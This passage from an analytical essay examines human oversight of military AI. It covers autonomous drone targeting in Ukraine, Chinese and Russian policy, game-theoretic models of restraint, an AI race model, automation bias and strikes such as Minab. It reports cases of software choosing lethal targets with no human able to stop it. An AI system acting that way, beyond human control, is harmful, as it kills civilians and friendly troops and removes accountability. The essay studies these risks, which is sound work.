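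Machine guidance alone does not explain the HX-2's reported problems. Sources told Bloomberg that the drones lacked some of the advertised AI tools and that jamming kept cutting their links to operators, according to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg: Ukraine and Germany Suspend HX-2 Drone Orders*. Helsing disputes the criticism. In Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, the company reports frontline success in Ukraine and hit rates at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

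More recent data show wider use of AI guidance but do not establish that accuracy has improved. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. Because this figure counts hits, it would rise tenfold even at a constant hit rate if units launched ten times as many guided drones. Overall, the evidence supports a large gain under heavy jamming but does not provide a reliable multiplier.

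### Weapons that choose their own targets

The argument against relying on oversight depends on how much a force gains by letting software choose the target, and none of these hit rates measures that. In 2025, CSIS found that humans chose the targets in Ukrainian forces and that the technology for full autonomy was not ready. By mid-2026, both countries were using more autonomous weapons.

Ukraine's Hornet drones can identify and track targets after flying to a designated area. Nick Brown of Janes, a defence intelligence company, said that Ukraine could send hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and AI would then direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). It is unclear from his description whether an operator confirms each target.

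The case for machine selection is strong here, because supply trucks move. A commander cannot pick out a particular truck before launch if it will be elsewhere when the drone arrives, and by then the drone is far beyond ordinary radio range. Horowitz, who wrote about the White House memorandum, credits greater autonomy, longer-range systems and success in the Black Sea with reversing recent Russian gains in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, but nobody has measured how much autonomy contributed.

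A Russian attack on 6 July is a weaker case for removing the human. Operators sent about six small drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front, without designating a target. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, so their controls could not be jammed. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, one drone's software probably chose the propane tanks. The drone missed and hit an apartment building, killing three people. Because a petrol station does not move, the operators could probably have marked the tanks on an image before launch and still avoided jamming.

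Ukraine may have tried something similar in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that a drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist that Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front that year. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered near Bakhmut, that they reportedly killed two Russian soldiers and that the mission was a one-off. If the account is true, it shows that such an attack is possible but gives little reason to think the attack was efficient.

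### More machines for each operator

The number of drones one person can run is roughly the length of a mission divided by the time she must spend on each drone. On a 20-minute flight, a pilot who steers until the last kilometre is busy for about 19 minutes, so automating that last kilometre does not free her to fly a second drone. If the drone flies itself and she spends two minutes confirming its target, she can in principle manage ten. Most of this gain comes from automating the flight. Human approval limits it only when many drones find targets at once, and if all ten do, the last one waits 18 minutes.

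Ukraine has a strong reason to want full autonomy, since Russia outnumbers it by roughly three to one in manpower. Azhnyuk hopes that it could multiply Ukraine's FPV force "by a factor of 100". He told The Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations were already feasible, but that "massive deployment" was a different challenge and not close to happening.

Evidence on swarms is thin and partly contradictory. In 2025 CSIS found only small experiments and no true swarms, in which drones communicate, decide and adapt together. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls autonomous swarms a battlefield staple, but its example is small groups of drones running software from the company Swarmer. These drones coordinate which one attacks first and when, which saves pilots some work but is a much narrower power than choosing targets.

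### What the errors cost

Drones per hit can also measure the effect of mistakes. Suppose guided drones hit something 75% of the time and one hit in five is on the wrong object. The force then needs 1.7 drones for each correct hit instead of 1.3. Guided drones would do as badly as average pilots under jamming only if four hits in five were wrong, so a commander who counted only wasted munitions could accept very unreliable software.

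But hitting a friendly patrol is much worse than wasting a drone on a decoy. At the same error rate, 100 hits include 20 on the wrong object. If one in ten of those is a group of friendly soldiers or civilians, the force has attacked two such groups to get its savings. Neither side appears to publish its real error rate. Friendly fire from automated weapons is an old problem. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

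Errors become more likely when conditions differ from those in training. NORDA's successful demonstration for The New York Times used a lone vehicle in daylight, with no branches or power lines in the way. In another Ukrainian trial, light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. Technicians at the front told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Bondar said that the software could tell a tank from a person, but that telling a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, remained an unsolved problem. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, said in December 2026 that target recognition in Russian systems still produces a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians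 plan to gain an advantage*.

Commanders respond by limiting where they use such weapons, so a force gains no advantage from them on the missions ruled out. Ukraine's long-range drones can navigate by matching the ground below to satellite images, and can steer themselves on the final approach, according to the ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). But The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let these drones select their own targets, because they spend so long over Russian cities. A specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error and threaten friendly forces or civilians.

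This reluctance may fade as the software improves or the war becomes more desperate. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, as Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported. For now, the gains differ greatly between tasks:

| Task | What software takes over | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a salvo of fast missiles | Approval of each shot | Very large: in the worked example, eight missiles in ten otherwise go unopposed |
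| Guiding a small drone through jamming | Steering, after a pilot picks the target | Large: from about 6.7 drones per hit to about 1.3, on interview figures; smaller against skilled pilots or fibre-optic drones |
| Manoeuvring in close air combat | Flying the aircraft | Probably large: a clear win in simulation, no published result from real flight |
| Hunting moving vehicles beyond radio range | Choice of target | Possibly large: no published hit or error rates |
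| Coordinating a small swarm | Order and timing of attacks | Uncertain: some saving in operators' time |
| Attacking people near civilians or friendly troops | Choice of target | Small or negative: the software cannot reliably tell them apart |
| Striking a bridge | Approval of the strike | Almost none: there are hours to decide |

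## Does an unrestrained rival make restraint irrational?

The argument against relying on oversight holds only if a rival has dropped human control, or soon will, and other states have a reason to copy it. American officials mostly have China and Russia in mind. Iran is often named alongside them, and Israel, an American ally and a rival of Iran, has long sold autonomous weapons. Public knowledge about these four states is a mixture of official declarations, outside observations and guesses about secret programmes.

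### What China declares

In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes him warning against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". In January the ministry had called swarms of autonomous drones "the new face of warfare", according to UA.News' *Geneva to discuss restrictions on autonomous lethal weapons*.

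China's detailed policy is looser than Jiang's words suggest. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for a UN expert group, the government proposed a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, which have all of these traits:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
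- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Few armies would want such a weapon, since it would attack its owner's troops as readily as the enemy's. Gerald Mako calls the line "remarkably narrow" in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) and notes that China kept to it through the UN expert meetings of 2025. An earlier Lawfare commentary warned that such a symbolic ban could implicitly legitimise weapons just outside it.

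China's ban would not even cover the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Nobody could stop the drones after launch, but they apparently searched for particular kinds of target, and nobody has reported that they learned in flight.

They would not qualify as "acceptable" either. China reserves that word for weapons that are always under human control and that people can suspend at any time. Taken literally, this is a demanding standard, because an operator cannot suspend a weapon whose radio link an enemy has jammed. But China leaves each country to choose its own measures, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry text calls only for "efforts" to ensure that humans can suspend the weapon. Mako concludes that the policy fits a human on the loop better than one who approves each attack.

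### What outsiders have seen of Chinese weapons

China has displayed a lot of hardware but has given little proof of how autonomous it is. The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* describes a truck that launches up to 48 drones, a large "mother ship" drone designed to release smaller ones, and armed robot dogs in a military parade. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *200 طائرة في شبكة واحدة… الصين تفتح باب "الحرب الآلية* reports that Chinese state television showed one operator running more than 200 drones and said they continued their mission under deliberate jamming, even after losing contact with the operator. If that is accurate, the operator lost the ability to suspend the drones, which China's own standard requires operators to have at all times.

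State television is not a neutral source on drone swarms. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports on an article in which even a research institute of the Chinese state-owned company CETC cautioned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. The institute also said that China was moving from small demonstrations to systematic deployment.

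Claims about what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) will field next rest mostly on patents and purchasing documents. In one patented simulation, engineers trained five defending drones on how hawks choose prey, and the defenders destroyed five attackers in 5.3 seconds. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read thousands of PLA procurement requests and found work on swarms that could identify, track and jointly attack targets by themselves, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Sam Bresnick, one of the researchers, told The Wall Street Journal that such a request shows what interests Beijing but doesn't mean the PLA has bought the system or ever will.

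### Why Beijing might keep people in charge

The Chinese Communist Party also has its own reasons to keep decisions at the top. Inside a PLA unit, a party committee oversees major decisions, and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) describes a debate in the army's newspaper about whether this arrangement is too slow for drone warfare. According to an October commentary, troops in recent wars missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level". The commentary proposed that a frontline unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards.

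In November, two air force researchers pointed to Ukraine's Delta software, which lets troops strike without further approval if the target is in their assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority. But the October paper would still keep strategic and campaign-level operations under central command, and American analysts doubt that the party will let officers decide.

A party that won't trust a captain with the decision to fire might not trust software with it either, but it could just as reasonably trust software more, since software has no political loyalties of its own and headquarters can set its limits in advance. The CSET researchers write that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and want AI decision systems partly to make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, sees a growing consensus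 in Chinese military writing that autonomous systems could outperform people on specific tactical missions. China's central command may therefore restrain its officers more than its machines.

### Russia, Israel and Iran

Russia's July attack is the closest thing to an observed case of a rival dropping human control, but the investigation found only that the software had probably chosen the target. In November, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* relayed a DPA news agency report that experts saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. The two accounts may define "fully autonomous" differently, or give different weight to a single attack.

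Russia and Israel oppose binding international rules, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Their opposition is weak evidence about how they fight, since the United States opposes such rules too.

Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper from the Centre for European Policy, write that Israeli and American operators have formal authority to approve or veto every target that AI proposes. They also cite investigative reports that Habsora, an Israeli system, recommended more sites to bomb in Gaza than any human analysts could have. They accuse Israel of eroding human control while keeping it in name.

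The evidence on Iran is the thinnest, so calling it unrestrained in its use of AI is a guess. Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed, normally flies to coordinates that people enter before launch, so a person has chosen the target. Küsters and Conradie list Iran with China and Russia as states that face no obligations comparable to those proposed for the West, but the AI targeting they describe in the Iran war is American.

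Calling these states "unrestrained" therefore goes beyond the evidence. They are also bound by the laws of war. China, for example, has joined a treaty that requires it to review whether new weapons are legal, although it reveals almost nothing about how it does so. But none of the four has accepted a limit on autonomy that outsiders could check, so a cautious military planner might reasonably assume the worst.

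### The prisoner's dilemma

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, says that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) quotes him in an account of a summit on military AI in Spain that February. Fewer than half of the countries represented signed a non-binding commitment to human oversight and testing, and the United States and China declined.

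Küsters and Conradie argue that one-sided limits on military AI are strategically defensible only if governments pair them with commitments that others can verify. Without verification, a promise of restraint is what game theorists call cheap talk. The state that keeps it is disadvantaged by slower decisions, while its rival has no reason to believe the promise and so no reason to change its own behaviour.

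An invented example shows when this reasoning holds. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human control. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one drops it, that state gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. If both drop it, each gets 2, because neither has an advantage and the fighting is faster and harder to stop.

Dropping control also exposes a state to accidents, such as attacks on its own troops or a strike that drives away an ally. Call the expected cost of these accidents to the state itself *s*, and subtract it from the payoff of any state that drops control. State A's payoffs then depend on *s* as follows:

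| Accident cost *s* | If B keeps control, A gets | If B drops control, A gets | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 by keeping, 3.25 by dropping | 1 by keeping, 1.75 by dropping | Always drop control |
| 0.75 | 3 by keeping, 2.75 by dropping | 1 by keeping, 1.25 by dropping | Do whatever B does |
| 1.25 | 3 by keeping, 2.25 by dropping | 1 by keeping, 0.75 by dropping | Always keep control |

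Brekelmans's description fits only when accidents do little harm. When that harm is 0.25, both states drop control and get a payoff of 1.75 each, although both would have had 3 if they had kept it. Above 0.5, a state no longer gains by being the only one to drop control. Above 1, it does better to keep control even if its rival has dropped it.

Between those two values, each state's choice depends on what it believes about the other. At 0.75, A should keep control if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be keeping it too. That threshold rises to 80% at 0.6 and falls to 20% at 0.9. Verification matters most in this range because it can give a state that already prefers mutual restraint enough confidence to act on that preference.

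Harm that falls only on the rival doesn't change these choices. Suppose that whenever B drops control, its errors reduce A's payoff by another 0.5. At an *s* of 0.25, A then gets 0.5 by keeping control and 1.25 by dropping it, so A still gains as much as before by dropping it. The outcome is worse for both states, but neither has a new reason to be careful. The same is true of harm to civilians in a third country, unless the state that causes it cares about them or loses support because of it. An accident that starts a war between A and B is different, because the state that caused it suffers part of the harm.

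Restraint can survive even when accidents do little harm, if the two states expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each keeps human control for as long as the other does, and drops it for good after a breach. At an *s* of 0.25, a state that drops control first gains 0.25 once and then loses 1.25 in every later round. It gains nothing overall if the chance of another round is at least one in six. But this works only if each state can see that the other has cheated, and a drone launcher looks the same from a satellite whether or not an officer approves the targets. A government that fears losing the war this month may also care little about later rounds.

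### How large are the accident costs?

Küsters and Conradie give two answers that are hard to reconcile. They say that one-sided limits need verification to make strategic sense, but also that the strategic benefits of oversight strongly counterbalance the delay it causes. A wrongful strike wastes munitions, hardens opponents and reduces support for the state at home and abroad. If those losses outweigh the harm from delay, *s* is high enough for a state to keep human control without any promise from its rival. They also hold that democracies have a moral duty to keep human control whatever their adversaries do, because an enemy's unlawful killing does not excuse one's own.

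No single value of *s* applies to every weapon. The military gain from dropping human approval also varies. It is very large in defending against a salvo of missiles and almost nothing in a planned strike on a bridge, so a state could rationally drop approval for missile defense and keep it for the bridge strike. Küsters and Conradie argue that urgency did not prevent a proper review in either the Gaza errors or the American strike on an Iranian school.

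The people who decide may also escape the consequences of accidents. Küsters and Conradie point out that blame for wrongful strikes can shift to poorly governed AI, and that companies selling such systems profit when nobody is clearly accountable. An official who expects the machine to be blamed will act as if *s* were lower than it is for the country.

### Racing to the Precipice

The two-state game treats the danger of dropping control as fixed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead modelled a race in which each competitor chooses how much danger to accept. Their model describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they suggest it also applies to other technological races with a large prize for finishing first.

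Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. At 0.6, there is a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success falls as its enmity rises, and at maximum enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

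Armstrong and colleagues then calculated the levels of safety at which no team would gain by changing its own choice. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is at its maximum, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

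More teams make the race more dangerous because a team bears the risk of its own shortcuts only if it wins. A team that knows nothing about capabilities expects to win half the time against one rival, but only one time in five against four. With more rivals, it therefore expects less harm from cutting safety, while the benefit of a higher score stays the same.

The race is more dangerous when the teams know their relative positions, because they can tell when it is close. Two teams without this knowledge take full precautions here, because a small cut in safety would rarely change who wins. If they learn that they are nearly level, they know that a small cut could decide the race. The leader then cuts its own safety until the other team no longer gains by undercutting it. With a lead of 0.3, it settles on a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

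Both results have exceptions. When enmity is low and shortcuts matter a lot, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than shortcuts, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race.

Military AI fits this model only in part. Drone warfare has no finish line, a force that fields a bad system can withdraw it, and one misdirected drone is not a disaster for every country. The model better fits a race for a decisive weapon, or AI in systems whose failure could start a nuclear war. Its most useful lesson for ordinary weapons is that people cut precautions when doing so makes them much faster. Engineers can partly reduce that gain by making human control faster.

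The finding about knowledge does not necessarily count against verification, because the teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas inspectors would find out whether a rival is keeping humans in control of its weapons. A state can hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it can be reassured if it learns that officers still approve the rival's strikes. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy about capabilities can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

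### Fear and race talk

States can end up in such a race even if none of them wants an advantage. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot rule out an attack, so they arm too, and the first state ends up no safer than before.

Autonomy makes the dilemma worse because much of it is software. A Chinese officer who reads that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command can't tell whether its drones will choose their own targets. An American officer who watches the Chinese swarm on television has the same problem. Each may prepare for the worst, and each will then see the other's preparations as confirmation. In a small example, a pilot in California controlled a record 50 drones at once in 2015, a Chinese state company broke the record in 2016, and the two countries repeated the pattern in 2017.

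Critics say that officials help create an arms race by describing it as inevitable. The two-state game shows how this could happen. At an accident cost of 0.75, suppose speeches and news reports lower A's estimate that B is keeping control from 60% to 40%. A's best choice changes from keeping control to dropping it, although B has not changed its behavior. If B notices, it will probably drop control too, which will make the officials' prediction seem correct.

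Officials on both sides already accuse their rivals of lacking restraint. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House accused competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight. Jiang had accused the United States of much the same thing three months earlier. Küsters and Conradie fear that appeals to military necessity can weaken legal commitments faster than lawyers or parliaments can respond, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example.

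The criticism has limits. If accidents do so little harm that a country gains by dropping human control whatever its rival does, softer language won't preserve that control. Speeches also didn't cause the jamming in Ukraine, which, according to Cheung and other analysts, has convinced the PLA of the value of drones that can carry out orders alone. And a warning that a rival has dropped human control may be true, and suppressing a true warning would leave a country unprepared. The criticism does support a higher standard of evidence. A procurement request or a television broadcast is not enough to justify giving up control over one's own weapons.

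### Wanting the enemy's weapons under control

A state has good reason to want people in control of its rival's weapons as well as its own. In the two-state game, A always does better if B keeps its weapons under human control. A's payoff is 2 higher if A does the same and 1.5 higher if it doesn't, before counting any damage that B's errors do to A.

A B drone patrolling a strait might mistake one of A's supply ships for a warship and attack it. If a B officer can recall the other drones and telephone A to explain, the two governments may contain the incident. If nobody can recall them, A has to decide within minutes whether a war has begun, and it has little reason to trust B's assurances while the drones keep attacking. Human control also makes a ceasefire easier to keep, because commanders can stop the weapons.

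Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, trace the case for restraint between adversaries to the economist Thomas Schelling. He argued that in war one side's loss does not always equal the other's gain, so even adversaries can benefit from the same limits. Fujimoto and Benz note that the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and nuclear forces for this reason while remaining enemies.

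A commander at war may welcome some of her enemy's mistakes, because an enemy whose drones attack decoys or its own trucks is easier to beat. But she can't choose where the errors fall, and some will hit her own side's towns. She may also cause some of the errors, because jamming the enemy's drones to protect her force gives the enemy a reason to build drones that need no operator.

A shared interest in control doesn't by itself produce an agreement. In November 2026 states agreed to spend two years drafting rules on autonomous weapons but did not settle whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Until states have an agreement they can verify, the case for one-sided restraint rests mainly on the accidents it prevents. The accident cost *s* is how much more harm a force does itself without human control than with it.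 If the officer at the screen approves every recommendation, including the wrong ones, *s* is close to zero, and human control slows the force without protecting it.

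## Can human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

How many wrong targets a human reviewer catches depends on her time, her information and her habits of mind.

### What review time buys

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 20 wrongful strikes go ahead, while hurried reviewers who catch 20% let 80 go ahead. Both arrangements keep humans in the loop. Dismissing the careful reviewers would add 80 wrongful strikes, but dismissing the hurried ones would add only 20, so a state has less reason to keep hurried reviewers.

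One person who spends 20 seconds on each target can review a list of about 1,000 targets in 5.6 hours. At ten minutes each, the review takes 167 hours, or about 21 people working one eight-hour shift. If the extra time raises the share of mistakes caught from 20% to 80%, preventing each wrongful strike takes less than three extra hours of staff work. An air force can easily spare that time for a list of fixed buildings drawn up weeks ahead, but a ship's crew with 24 seconds to launch an interceptor can't spend ten minutes checking a target.

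Reviewers can also reject correct targets. If they reject 5% of the 900 correct ones, the force loses 45 useful strikes. A commander hears about those rejections the same day but may learn of a wrongful strike weeks later or never, so he has a reason to press for quicker approval.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, starts as a way to save effort. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) explain in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that people let the system's output replace their own search for information. For example, an analyst checks whether the software has labelled a shape as a rocket launcher instead of judging for herself whether it is one. She may then act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from a machine.

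Deferring to a machine does the most harm when the person would have done better alone. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the Maven targeting software correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's rate fell below 30%. An analyst who accepted every label would have dropped from 84% to about 60%. The software may have improved since, but a reviewer still needs to know which conditions it handles badly.

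Attention also fades when nothing goes wrong. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, in research prompted by wartime radar operators who missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. They caught noticeably fewer after the first half hour.

This loss of vigilance can get worse as the machine improves. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, instead of 100. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target now sees an error about every 33 minutes, instead of about every three. If her catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, she misses eight errors, which is still fewer than the 20 she missed before. But she now prevents only two wrongful strikes instead of 80, which strengthens the case of officials who want to cut her job to save money.

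Analysts learn to recognise a camouflaged launcher by studying hundreds of images themselves. If software does the searching, experienced analysts get less practice and their skill fades, while new ones may never learn. The force still depends on these analysts for the cases that the software handles worst.

Time pressure makes these problems worse. Approving a target takes one click, while refusing it means finding a reason, explaining it and delaying everyone who is waiting. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that software shapes the decision before the reviewer sees it, by ranking and filtering the information, and that people question a system less the longer it performs well. The essay presents no measurements, but experiments have tested parts of its argument.

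### Experiments with AI advice

An experiment on automation bias has to separate excessive trust from sensible trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, does this with ten aircraft-identification tasks. Participants judge whether an aircraft is friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. The researchers record each participant's decisions before and after advice, which comes from either an AI or a human analyst, with high or low confidence, and is either right or wrong, in all eight combinations. A participant who abandons a correct answer because of wrong advice has trusted it too much. If this happens more often when the advice comes from an AI, the difference is due to the source being a machine.

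Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The results supported their hypothesis that reliance on AI depends on how much people already know about it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

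These findings suggest that a short course on a new targeting system might make wary recruits overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so a course might have a different effect. They also surveyed the public because they saw no reason to think that military staff would identify aircraft differently. That is plausible for a simple matching task but less so for targeting, which takes long training and in which a mistake can kill.

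Professional experience seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence for it. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. The survey suggests that much of the bias came from this lack of incentive to check.

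This is good news for a trained analyst with time to work. But a targeting cell ordered to produce hundreds of targets by morning is rewarded for speed, as the online workers were.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

In two well-known disasters, crews had the authority to hold fire and used it badly or not at all. In one of them, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported a military code and a descent towards the ship, as if a fighter were attacking. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation suggested that the crew, under stress, had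 unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 trusted data that was wrong. On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the crew shot it down, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

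A general instruction to trust the software more might have saved the passengers of Flight 655, but it would also have made the Patriot shootdowns that killed three airmen more likely. An instruction to trust it less would have had the opposite effects. Crews need a way to tell, in the minute or so they have, whether to believe a particular reading. The Patriot crews needed a second source of information, such as a working link to a headquarters that knew where friendly aircraft were flying.

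### Lavender

The best-known allegation of cursory human review concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

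If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking a target's sex could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. Even an attentive officer doing this check would miss most of the likely errors.

The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts must independently examine each target to check that it complies with international law and the army's own rules. There is no public count of the people who died because of mistaken entries. The officers' accounts are detailed and agree on important points, but outsiders cannot check them against the army's records.

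### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon has not made its findings public. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth told staff in October that they meant to withhold the report until after the November elections.

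The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as military when staff loaded it into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

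Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and were reassured when it didn't. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

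Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed alerts about severely outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The alerts were part of the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If both accounts are right, junior staff were counting on software to warn them while their superiors ignored its warnings.

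None of this shows that an AI chose the school. Investigators examined whether AI models were to blame, as The New York Times (2026) reported in March. In the same month, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list. Albergotti argued that AI might even have prevented the strike, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet would have revealed the school. This is compatible with the later account from inside the investigation. People made the original mistake, and it went uncorrected because of haste, missing checks and misplaced trust in software.

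American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. But the enemy did not force this pace. The United States chose when the war would begin, and Minab was a fixed site on a list that Central Command had maintained for years.

Hegseth had also dismantled most of the teams that worked to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the school before the strike. At ten minutes per target, ten people could have reviewed 1,000 targets in just over two working days, while one person would have needed 21 days. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

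### Are people better without the machine?

Soldiers also make mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former leader of a US Army Ranger platoon, recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he gave permission to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would still keep a person in charge of the decision in close ground combat, where a figure in a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot.

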